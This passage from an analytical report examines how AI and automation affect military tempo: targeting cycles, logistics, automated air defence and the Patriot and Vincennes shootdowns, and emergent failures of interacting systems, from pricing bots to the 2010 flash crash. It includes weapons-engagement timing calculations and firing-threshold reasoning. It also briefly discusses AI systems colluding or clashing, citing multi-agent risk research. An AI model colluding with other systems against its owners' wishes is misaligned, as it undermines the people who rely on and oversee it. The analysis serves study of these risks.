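| Planning 120 times faster | 44 min 8 s | 1.36 |
| Planning takes no time at all | 44 min | 1.36 |
| 120 times faster, then a check of three options at 1 minute each | 47 min 8 s | 1.27 |
| 120 times faster, then a check of ten options at 1 minute each | 54 min 8 s | 1.11 |
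| 120 times faster, then a check of ten options at 90 seconds each | 59 min 8 s | 1.01 |
| Planning unchanged, everything else takes half as long | 38 min | 1.58 |

Making planning seven times faster already saves most of the time that faster planning can save, so it matters little whether a tool is seven, 120 or 400 times faster than people. The time spent checking its output matters much more. If experts need a minute and a half to check each of the ten options, the staff save less than a minute overall. A tool that offers its three best options could therefore speed up the force more than one that offers ten. Halving the time spent on everything other than planning would help more than making planning instant.

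The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the rest of the process stays the same. Ten officers could each check one option at the same time, which would cut the cycle to about 45 minutes. Software could also keep a draft plan up to date before any target appears, so that nobody has to wait for a plan. Or the commander could keep the 60-minute cycle and use the saved time to compare plans, which might improve decisions without raising the tempo.

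Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Targeting* that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless the force also changes who decides, who validates the information and how people supervise the work. Their main example is the air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the flying day.

The cycle begins with 12 hours of turning guidance into objectives. Staff then spend 24 hours building a list of targets, 30 hours matching them with weapons and aircraft, and six hours writing the order, which goes out 12 hours before flying begins. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that software could accelerate the three middle stages. These stages add up to 60 hours, but two of them overlap by 12 hours, so all three take 48 hours in total. Even if software completed them instantly, the cycle would still take 24 hours instead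 of 72, so it could become at most three times faster.

Their predictions fall well short of that limit. They estimate that allocating aircraft to missions, one part of the work, would take a few hours instead of the present 12 to 18. No tool yet manages the whole cycle, though they point out that delivery companies solve a similar scheduling problem every day.

A more flexible cycle might matter as much as a shorter one. The target list normally locks 36 hours before flying begins, because adding a target late may mean reassigning aircraft, tankers and escorts throughout the plan. This repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, the American commander during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, who sometimes waited three or four days for attacks on a few dozen targets that were already on file but had suddenly become important. The faster procedure for unexpected targets couldn't handle that many,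 since only a few aircraft were on call. Beckett, an American air force officer, found that the planned cycle lagged even in the low-intensity campaign against Islamic State. Shortening this cycle would affect tempo across a whole theatre, which is a stronger reason to want AI in planning than saving almost 16 minutes on one strike.

### Twenty people for two thousand

The evidence usually given that this has already happened is a comparison from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people did targeting work that once took some 2,000. CSET's 2024 study drew on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise in June 2023. It examined how the Army got the software built, and deliberately left out details of a system still in use.

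The staff numbers are therefore rough counts, and the claim of equal performance comes without figures for targets per hour, delay or errors. The 1,000 decisions an hour that the Army often mentions was a hope for the future. The two staff counts may also cover different groups, because the 2,000 were staff who supported the 2003 targeting cell, while the 20 were only the people in the new cell. At least 21 software companies had worked on the system, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises.

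Others have since made larger and smaller claims. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs part of Maven, said the 20 people could "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell, according to Breaking Defense. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the Army's work on Maven, has cited a classified study. It found that staff could plan an operation the size of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which relies on The Economist. Planning a war and attacking urgent targets are different jobs, so the two ratios needn't agree, but neither measures time.

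A tenfold reduction in staff would still be important, and it could raise tempo indirectly. If one headquarters can run ten small targeting teams instead of one large one, it can handle ten times as many targets, though each still takes an hour. Its throughput (the work it completes per hour) rises, but its latency (the delay in handling any one target) doesn't change. Higher throughput helps against an enemy with thousands of fixed positions, but it helps less against a missile launcher that drives away after ten minutes.

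### What becomes scarce when prediction is cheap

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, has an economic explanation for why speeding up one task may speed up the whole operation so little. He developed it with the economist Avi Goldfarb in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), and then alone in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*.

On this account, a decision needs data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means working out missing information from available information, such as identifying the vehicle in a blurred photograph or forecasting its route. AI makes prediction much easier. Judgement means deciding which outcomes are better and by how much. Software might estimate an 80% chance that a truck carries rockets and a 10% chance that a family is in the house beside it, but somebody still has to decide whether destroying the truck is worth the risk to the family.

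When an input becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and the things used with it become more valuable. If bread is cheap, for example, shops sell more butter. Similarly, an army that can make thousands of predictions needs more reliable data to make them and more people who can decide how to act on them. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that the enemy will attack both the data and people's judgement. They also expect the organisation to become more complicated and harder to coordinate as it tries to supply both.

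Lindsay thinks good data and clear judgement are unusually hard to come by in war. Wars are rare, opponents hide and lie, and allies or branches of one government may disagree about what they are fighting for. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell list eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning. Only one, some tolerance for error, seems to Lindsay easier to meet in war. Another condition is that the pattern the machine has to learn shouldn't change quickly. If AI makes war faster, its training data will go out of date sooner, a familiar problem in Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their drones and jamming.

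The American trials fit this argument quite well. In the 18th Airborne Corps, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less reliable and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when their accuracy fell. In DASH-3, a company had prepared the data for the best tool, and people had written down the commander's intent, the purpose of the operation and the desired end state. The software planned very well with the data and much of the judgement already supplied.

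Those who think AI has already transformed the tempo of war point to how armies have used it. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes more cautiously of AI's potential to change warfare's "cognitive speed and scale". Lindsay joked that war at machine speed is always ten years away, but the strikes on Iran make that look out of date.

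Lindsay's main argument holds up better against the Iranian example. A count of targets measures throughput, and the tenfold figure depends on an untestable estimate of what the same force could have done without Maven. Staff can also prepare many of the targets for an opening attack long in advance, especially fixed ones such as buildings and runways. Lindsay accepts that AI can work well in war when the problem is stable and an organisation has arranged its data and procedures around it. He and his critics disagree about how much of war is like that. The first day of a planned air campaign fits those conditions much better than the third week, when the surviving launchers have moved and their crews have learned what gets them detected.

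They also disagree about whether better administration can fix the shortage of data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think it can fix much of the shortage. They give the example of a target that needs four long-range missiles. A squadron has two F-35 fighters that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots are free. The pilots' qualifications are already recorded in a local file, but unless the planning software also has access to them, someone has to call the squadron and ask whether the pilots may use that missile.

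An outdated copy of a target list can be more dangerous than a missing one. Planners exchange these lists as spreadsheets and slides, and the copies stop matching. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list and another keeps working from yesterday's file, aircraft may bomb a place that the force has decided to protect. A shared database would make this planning faster and safer.

Most of these examples, though, concern an army's information about itself, which a general can improve by ordering his squadrons to share their training records. Lindsay's case is strongest for information about the enemy, which a general can't fix by giving orders because the other side can keep using decoys.

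### Shells, trucks and damage reports

Ammunition supply limits tempo however quickly a force makes decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that if Maven lets artillery units fire faster, they will run out of ammunition sooner. The units report their stocks and expected needs for the next one to three days, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Logistics staff then coordinate orders and deliveries by voice, email and chat.

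A battery that receives 480 shells a day can fire an average of 20 an hour. If better targeting lets it fire 60 an hour, it runs out after eight hours, and its average over the day is still 20. The commander may want to concentrate fire this way to support an attack, but he can't repeat it until more shells arrive. Software could plan the delivery in minutes and choose a safer road, but the trucks would still take hours to drive it and could bring only the shells the depot has.

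Damage assessment also limits tempo. The number of targets awaiting assessment equals the number struck per day multiplied by the delay in days. A force that strikes 100 targets a day and assesses each one a day later has about 100 targets whose condition it doesn't know. If it strikes 1,000 a day with the same delay, it has about 1,000. To keep the backlog at 100, it would have to assess each target within about 2.4 hours of striking it.

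AI can help assess the damage from an attack by sorting imagery and mission reports, and Maven already supports this work. But an analyst needs a picture taken after the attack, and the aircraft or satellite that could take it may be busy looking for new targets. Until the picture comes, planners have to guess whether the attack worked. They may waste scarce bombs on a target that is already destroyed, or send aircraft past an air-defence battery that still works.

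## Weapons that act with almost no delay

Staff who lose an hour to planning can often still attack that day, but a warship may have only half a minute to respond to an incoming missile. Armed forces have built weapons that can detect the missile and fire within that time. These weapons remove only part of the delay between sensing and acting, though people sometimes say they remove all of it.

Some of the delay, or latency, is physical. A radar pulse takes about 0.2 milliseconds to reach a missile 28 kilometres away and come back. A computer needs several pulses to work out the missile's course, and an interceptor needs seconds to reach the missile. Better equipment can shorten these delays but can't remove them. The rest is deliberation, the time somebody takes to work out what the object is and whether to shoot. A force can deliberate beforehand so that it doesn't delay firing.

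Pre-delegation means deciding in advance the conditions under which a machine or subordinate may act without asking. Suppose a captain decides on Monday that the ship's gun may fire at anything that approaches below 50 metres at more than 250 metres per second. If the gun fires on Thursday, the only decision to fire was the one the captain made on Monday. He had time then to think and take advice, which he wouldn't have had with a missile on its way, but he couldn't know what would be in the air on Thursday.

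White calls this putting humans "before the loop" and thinks it may become the commander's biggest responsibility. He thinks commanders should require near-certainty before a machine acts in an ambiguous crisis, but accept less certainty in a fast defensive fight.

### A warship's time budget

A ship's radar can't see a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres is roughly:

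radar horizon = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

The radar horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the missile's heights in metres. The factor of 4.12 allows for the way the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in 31 seconds.

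The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they must stop the missile at least 5 km away, they need five seconds to establish its track and five to check its identity, and their interceptor averages 700 metres per second. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) implies about that speed for missiles fired by the cruiser USS Vincennes. On that ship, 17 seconds also passed between the captain turning the firing key and the first missile leaving.

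| Seconds left after allowing for | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (horizon to ship) | 92 | 31 |
| The last 5 km, which the missile must not enter | 75 | 25 |
| The interceptor's flight | 68 | 18 |
| Establishing a track | 63 | 13 |
| Checking identity | 58 | 8 |
| A 17-second launch delay, as on the Vincennes | 41 | −9 |

A person has 41 to 58 seconds to decide how to respond to the slower missile, enough to ask a colleague one or two questions. Against the faster one, a person has eight seconds if the launcher responds instantly, enough to press a button but not to investigate anything. With the Vincennes's launch delay, the crew would be too late to stop the faster missile even if they decided instantly.

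If the crew want to see whether the first interceptor missed, take three seconds to judge, and still stop the missile 5 km out with a second interceptor, they have to launch the first one earlier. Against the slower missile, they have to launch it about 15 seconds earlier. Against the faster one, they would have to launch before the missile came over the horizon.

The crew could gain much more time by raising the radar. An aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect either missile from about 235 km away, giving 13 minutes' warning of the slower one and more than four of the faster one. The ship would need a reliable link to the aircraft, but the earlier warning could do more to keep a person involved than any improvement in the software.

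### What the operator does

Most air-defence systems have several settings, from a person ordering each launch to software firing unless someone stops it, so a system's name alone doesn't show who decides to fire.

Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. It can fire automatically, but on the Vincennes people ordered the launch. Only the captain and the tactical action officer had authority to release weapons. Other officers and sailors pressed a sequence of buttons to select and assign a missile, and the captain turned a key. The crew had delegated some of the earlier steps to software. One stored rule labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was flying very high at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots, but the rule couldn't fire a missile.

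The Phalanx gun can search, track and fire by itself in automatic mode, while the operator watches and can stop it. In manual mode, the operator gives the order to fire. On the day of the 1988 shootdown, the Vincennes's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on. It couldn't shoot until someone changed that setting, even though an inventory might list it as an automatic weapon.

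The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called its operation in Iraq in 2003 "largely automatic". The software classified whatever the radar detected, and the Army trained crews to trust it. Even so, in one of that year's accidents the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

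White lists Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, among the systems that automatically predict a threat's path and launch interceptors. The claim is common, but he gives no evidence for it, and a system that predicts paths automatically could still need a person to approve the launch.

Rocket flight times don't prove that Iron Dome always fires without approval either. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees to hit something *R* metres away flies for √(2*R*/9.8) seconds, or about 45 seconds for a target 10 km away and 90 seconds for one 40 km away. Detection and the interceptor's flight take up some of that time, but an operator could often still approve a launch against a single rocket, though probably not check the software's calculation. Approving launches against dozens of rockets at once would be much harder. People who make the claim may be confusing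 what the system can do with how crews normally use it.

Some armoured vehicles carry systems that automatically shoot down rocket-propelled grenades. In the Harvard International Review interview *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre described these systems as a clearer case for automatic fire, because a grenade would hit before a soldier could see it, decide and press a button. He said that the weapons then used this way were all defensive and had a supervisor who could stop them. But a grenade arrives too quickly for the supervisor to stop the system from firing at it, so the supervisor can only stop the system from firing at later ones.

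### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and hit the second Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator.

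The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributing factors. One was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. The developers had made it broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent also matched it. The inquiry thought the definition should have covered only the threat from Iraq.

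The identification check also failed. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's transponder before take-off, but there is no firm evidence that it responded to any signal during the mission. Investigators suspected a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The airmen couldn't follow the procedure for aircraft with a broken transponder because they didn't know theirs was broken. The Patriot crew also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used.

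Better communications might have made up for this. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around it. The inquiry thought such a picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Waiting would probably have saved the airmen too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to fire early and to recognise threats rather than false alarms.

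The American inquiry put more weight on the Tornado's failed transponder. According to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials said the failure had led the Patriot system to misidentify the jet, and the inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful because transponders will sometimes fail, and the other safeguards exist for when they do.

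Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 near Karbala. Two batteries had mistaken his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The official inquiry found that soldiers had also broken standard launch procedures. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings, and the published summary didn't explain the misidentification.

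Agreement between two batteries adds little assurance if both use the same software and rules. An article reprinted by the AI Incident Database relays a CBS reporter's account of other, earlier warning signs. According to the reporter, Patriot screens showed ballistic missiles where there were friendly aircraft or nothing at all. The reporter also saw a technician from the manufacturer burst into a command post, shouting at the crew not to shoot.

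The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the software had correctly flagged all nine missiles and mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have flagged about four friendly aircraft, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. With 900 enemy missiles and the same error rate, fewer than 1% of the alarms would have been false. This helps explain the Board's view that the automatic approach suited a heavy missile attack but not the war the crews fought.

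### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and two missiles killed everyone on board, roughly 290 people.

The crew's first mistake was misidentifying the airliner. An operator sent out an identification signal, briefly received a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14. He had aimed the device at the area around the airport, and it didn't follow the airliner automatically, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis recorded only the airliner's own code, and one officer suggested to Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial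 flight, but the crew continued to identify it as an F-14.

Rogers told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. They agreed but told him to warn it first, and it didn't answer the warnings. At 20 miles he held his fire, partly because the ship had detected no military radar signals from the aircraft. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks in the control room.

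The airliner was climbing, and the ship's data showed this throughout, but when it was between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. The air-warfare officer advising Rogers could have checked the altitude on his console, but he relayed the report. Rogers was watching large screens that couldn't display altitude as it changed. He decided to fire within about 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent.

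Rogers had little time to think during the seven minutes. He learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and he spent most of the next three on the gunboats and the jammed gun. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, concluded that Rogers's real decision took less than a minute. Rogers thought he couldn't wait much longer, because the aircraft was coming within range to attack the ship.

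Crist and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both defended Rogers's decision but disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Crowe doubted it, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and could have attacked from its true altitude. The timing supports Crist's view, because Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles and changed his mind soon after hearing the report. But Rogers was also running out of time, so the timing can't prove whether the report or the time pressure mattered more.

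Crowe also argued that the F-14 mistake changed little, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Naval guidance in the Gulf gave that kind of label to all aircraft coming from Iran, so the crew had to prove that an aircraft was harmless within minutes, during a gunfight. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance.

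The correct altitude was in the computer, but whether a machine would have done better depends on its firing rule. If Rogers had programmed Aegis to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, the ship would have fired more than a minute earlier. If he had also required the aircraft to be descending, the ship would have held its fire.

### What the failures had in common

| | Tornado, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 |
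|---|---|---|
| Classification rule | Software applied a definition broad enough to include a Tornado | Guidance treated aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies |
| Training | Crew learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Crew had trained together but had never been in combat, and one air-defence officer had qualified only on the job |
| Information | No transponder reply and no wide picture of the airspace | Correct altitude on the consoles, but the captain's adviser didn't check it |
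| Time | About a minute | About seven minutes from detection, but under one for the captain's decision |
| Where the main error began | In the software, and the crew accepted it | With the crew, whose reports contradicted the ship's data |

In both cases, the crew took the aircraft's silence as evidence that it was hostile. That is reasonable, because an attacker has no reason to identify himself. But a harmless aircraft may also be silent because its transponder is broken or its pilot is listening to another frequency, so a crew that treats silence as proof will eventually shoot at someone harmless.

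The cases suggest different remedies. After the Patriot accidents, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. More control would have helped the Patriot crew only if they had also had a working link to their headquarters. The crew of the Vincennes already had that control and accurate sensors, but they still shot down an airliner. Crowe wanted displays that separated crucial information from everything else and showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

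### When automatic fire is tolerable

A simple calculation shows why automatic fire is easier to justify in some places than in others. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching object is really an attacker. Let *L* be the number of lives that shooting it down would save if it is, and *C* the number of people shooting it down would kill if it isn't. Holding fire then costs *pL* lives on average, and firing costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Firing costs fewer lives if:

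*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a radar track might be an attacker that would kill 50 people. If it might instead be a jet with a crew of two, firing makes sense when the probability that it is an attacker is above about 4%. If it might instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, that probability has to be above 85%. The calculation leaves out a great deal, including the chance that a mistake starts a war, but it shows that the same radar track could justify firing over an empty sea but not beneath an air route.

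Automatic defence works best when the task is narrow, the threat is known and the defenders control the area. Almost nothing harmless flies five metres above the waves at 300 metres per second, so a tight rule can recognise a missile that does, and engineers can test the rule against known missiles. The defenders can also keep their own aircraft away, which is why the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. If nothing friendly is nearby, a false alarm wastes only an interceptor. The Patriot crews in Kuwait lacked two of these protections, since their software defined the threat broadly and the aircraft return route was planned without considering where the batteries stood.

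The Vincennes case already went beyond this kind of defence, because the crew fired at what they thought was an aircraft that might attack, rather than at a missile on its way. A missile in flight shows that someone has attacked, but an aircraft can turn round or have no hostile purpose. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark by mistake in 1987, American commanders received rules that stressed they didn't have to wait to be shot at. Those rules are understandable when waiting could sink the ship, but they make the decision to fire depend on judging intent.

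In an attack on land, most of the remaining conditions aren't met either. A lorry carrying ammunition can look and move like one carrying food, so no precise physical rule can tell them apart. The attacker usually can't clear civilians from the area or control what else enters it. The enemy can also change how its vehicles look, and Scharre thinks people still cope with new situations better than machines do.

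The need for speed is also a weaker justification for skipping checks in attack. A parked aircraft or a bridge isn't about to hit anyone, so the attacker can normally take another minute to check. A rocket launcher preparing to fire is a harder case because people may die if the attacker waits, but the crew may also have moved the launcher and left a decoy.

Scharre's other strong reason for removing the person is that the enemy may cut a robotic aircraft's radio link. This could apply deep in enemy territory even when there is no hurry, and some attack drones already use terminal guidance to continue without a link. But without the link, a supervisor can't order the weapon to hold fire. If its target definition is as broad as the Patriot's was, nobody can correct it before it attacks.

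## Why interacting automated systems behave unpredictably

Engineers can test a Patriot battery against a Tornado aircraft to find out whether the battery's definition of a missile is too broad. Testing is harder when the opponent is also automated and reacts to the battery, because each system's output becomes the other's input, and together they can behave in ways that nobody designed.

Interacting systems can behave as a group in ways that none of their separate rules specifies, which researchers call emergent behaviour. For example, traffic on a busy motorway can stop even though every driver is following a sensible rule. One driver brakes slightly, and each driver behind brakes a little harder to be safe, until the cars a mile back come to a halt.

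In a malfunction, by contrast, some part fails to do what its makers intended, as the Tornado's transponder probably did in 2003, and an engineer can replace it. With emergent behaviour, every part may pass its own test, so somebody has to change how the parts respond to each other.

### Two sellers and a textbook

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen wrote in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that both sellers were evidently using pricing software. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

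Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be cheapest by a small margin. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed to charge more than profnath did.

Together, the two rules multiplied the price in each round by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Prices therefore rose by about 27% a day, and bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the first price Eisen's laboratory saw for bordeebook's copy, $2,198,177.95. Applying the two rules ten times to that price gives almost exactly the peak, so they account for the whole rise.

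A book that started at $100 would take about 52 rounds to reach the peak. That is 52 days at one round a day or 52 seconds at one round a second, and the book passes through the same prices in both cases. The faster rate only leaves less time to intervene. If rounds are daily and the seller notices the problem after one round, the price is 27% too high. If rounds run every second and the seller takes a minute to react, the price is about 1.6 million times too high.

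Somebody eventually noticed, and on 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Lowering the price without changing either rule would have restarted the climb, with another peak about 51 days later. Eisen noted that neither program had a sanity check. If profnath's software had capped its price at $1,000, the climb from $100 would have stopped in about the tenth round.

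### An opponent whose rules are secret

Profnath could have tested its rule and still missed the danger. If it had simulated a rival who copied its price, the price would have fallen by 0.17% a round, taking about 400 rounds to halve, and profnath would have seen nothing alarming. But the product of the two sellers' multipliers determines whether prices rise or fall, and profnath knew only its own. Any rival multiplier above about 1.0017 would have made the prices climb.

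An armed force has the same problem when it tests its weapons in simulations. Its own engineers write both sides, so the simulated enemy's rules are the engineers' guesses. The real enemy hides its rules, may save some of them for wartime and can change them overnight. Paul Scharre said in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that even if American systems work well in testing, nobody knows how they might interact with the enemy's.

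More computing power only partly solves the problem of unpredictability. Ten systems with five settings each have nearly 9.8 million possible combinations of settings, and a force that owns all ten could test every combination with enough computers. But it can't test a setting that nobody on its own side has thought of.

Simulations are still useful because engineers can test a system against thousands of invented opponents and find out which kinds cause trouble. A tester at profnath could have found the 1.0017 threshold this way. Engineers can also build in a limit that works against any opponent, like the $1,000 ceiling, but in war an enemy who discovers the limit can exploit it. Eisen worked out both sellers' rules by watching a web page for a few days, and he and his friends soon started thinking about how to take advantage of them.

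### Systems that learn, and systems that fail alike

Software that learns from experience can behave differently in use from how it behaved in testing. For example, a drone might have two radio channels, A and B, and after each attempt pick the one that the enemy's jammer wasn't using. If the jammer always stays on A in testing, the drone moves to B, has no more trouble and passes.

Now give the jammer a simple form of learning too, so that it always moves to the drone's last channel.

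| Round | Drone's channel | Jammer's channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Jammed |
| 2 | B | A | Clear |
| 3 | B | B | Jammed |
| 4 | A | B | Clear |
| 5 | A | A | Jammed |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the pair repeat the same four rounds and the drone loses its link half the time. A test that ended after round 2 would also have been misleading, because it would have shown the drone escaping.

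*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists cycles like this among the dangers of systems that adapt to each other, along with chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they determine the outcome. Chaos makes prediction hard even for someone who knows every rule. If a measurement error doubles in each round, ten rounds multiply it by about 1,000. Making the sensors 1,000 times more accurate therefore gains only ten more rounds of useful forecasting. Those rounds last ten days if the systems interact once a day, but only a hundredth of a second if they interact 1,000 times a second.

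Another danger is that many copies of one system can make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 drones each have a 1% chance of mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more make the mistake together is less than one in a million. But if all 100 run the same software and see the bus from the same angle, they might all be wrong together 1% of the time. Testing a single drone can't reveal the difference, because its error rate is 1% in both cases.

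Software makes this kind of failure more likely because it is cheap to copy. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can spread the huge cost of training one model over millions of copies. An army could protect itself by using several different models, but it would have to pay for, test and maintain all of them.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the systems' goals. *Miscoordination* happens between systems with the same goal, as when two friendly drones fire their only missiles at the same tank. *Conflict* happens between systems with different goals. *Collusion* is cooperation that people didn't want, as when pricing programs together keep prices high. Conflict can happen even if every system does exactly what its owner wants, because the owners may want incompatible things, so making each side's AI more obedient doesn't make a clash between them safe.

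They complain that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon have to interact. They recommend testing groups of systems together and checking how well the results match real use. That comparison is especially hard to make for weapons, because the first realistic trial against an enemy's system may be a battle.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide much better records. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares briefly fell by more than 1,000 points. Nearly $1 trillion in market value temporarily disappeared, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Wall Street’s ‘Flash Crash’ Trader Will be Extradited to the U.S* (2016).

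Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the 2010 flash crash in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints their summary. Traders were already nervous about European debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen 55% since the morning.

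At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price, and finished the sale in 20 minutes. When the company had last made a sale of this size, it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

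The 9% rule works if heavy trading means plenty of buyers. On 6 May much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell quickly and avoid holding much for long. They bought some of the fund's contracts and soon sold them. Their selling added to the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

High-frequency traders then started passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that much trading leads to about 2,400 further sales, even though hardly any new buyers had arrived. Offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

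At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 while the price rose, so its selling alone was not enough to keep the price down.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how the pause works. It starts when a cascade of orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way, or a little over half a per cent. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades go through. An auction then sets a new price. Five seconds was too short for most people to work out what was happening, so the pause probably helped by letting offers to buy accumulate.

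CME Group, which owns the exchange, credited the pause with helping the recovery. It pointed out that the E-mini stopped falling at that moment while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and the evidence comes from only one afternoon, but the contrast supports its claim.

Other automatic pauses made the crisis worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far. Each stop protected the firm, but so many firms stopped at about the same time that some shares had almost no buyers left. Sellers who had agreed to take any price received as little as a penny a share, while other trades went through at $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

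A pause that covered everyone therefore helped, but when traders paused separately, those still trading had fewer partners. The exchanges soon proposed a shared pause for individual shares as well. According to the SEC, trading in any S&P 500 share would stop across the whole market for five minutes if its price had moved by more than 10% in the previous five minutes.

### The argument over the cause

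The trading records don't support White's simple explanation that competing high-frequency programs caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade, account by account, on the day of the crash, 6 May, and the three days before it. They found 15 high-frequency accounts, which handled about 34% of trading on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. As prices fell that day, these accounts responded to price changes much as they had earlier in the week.

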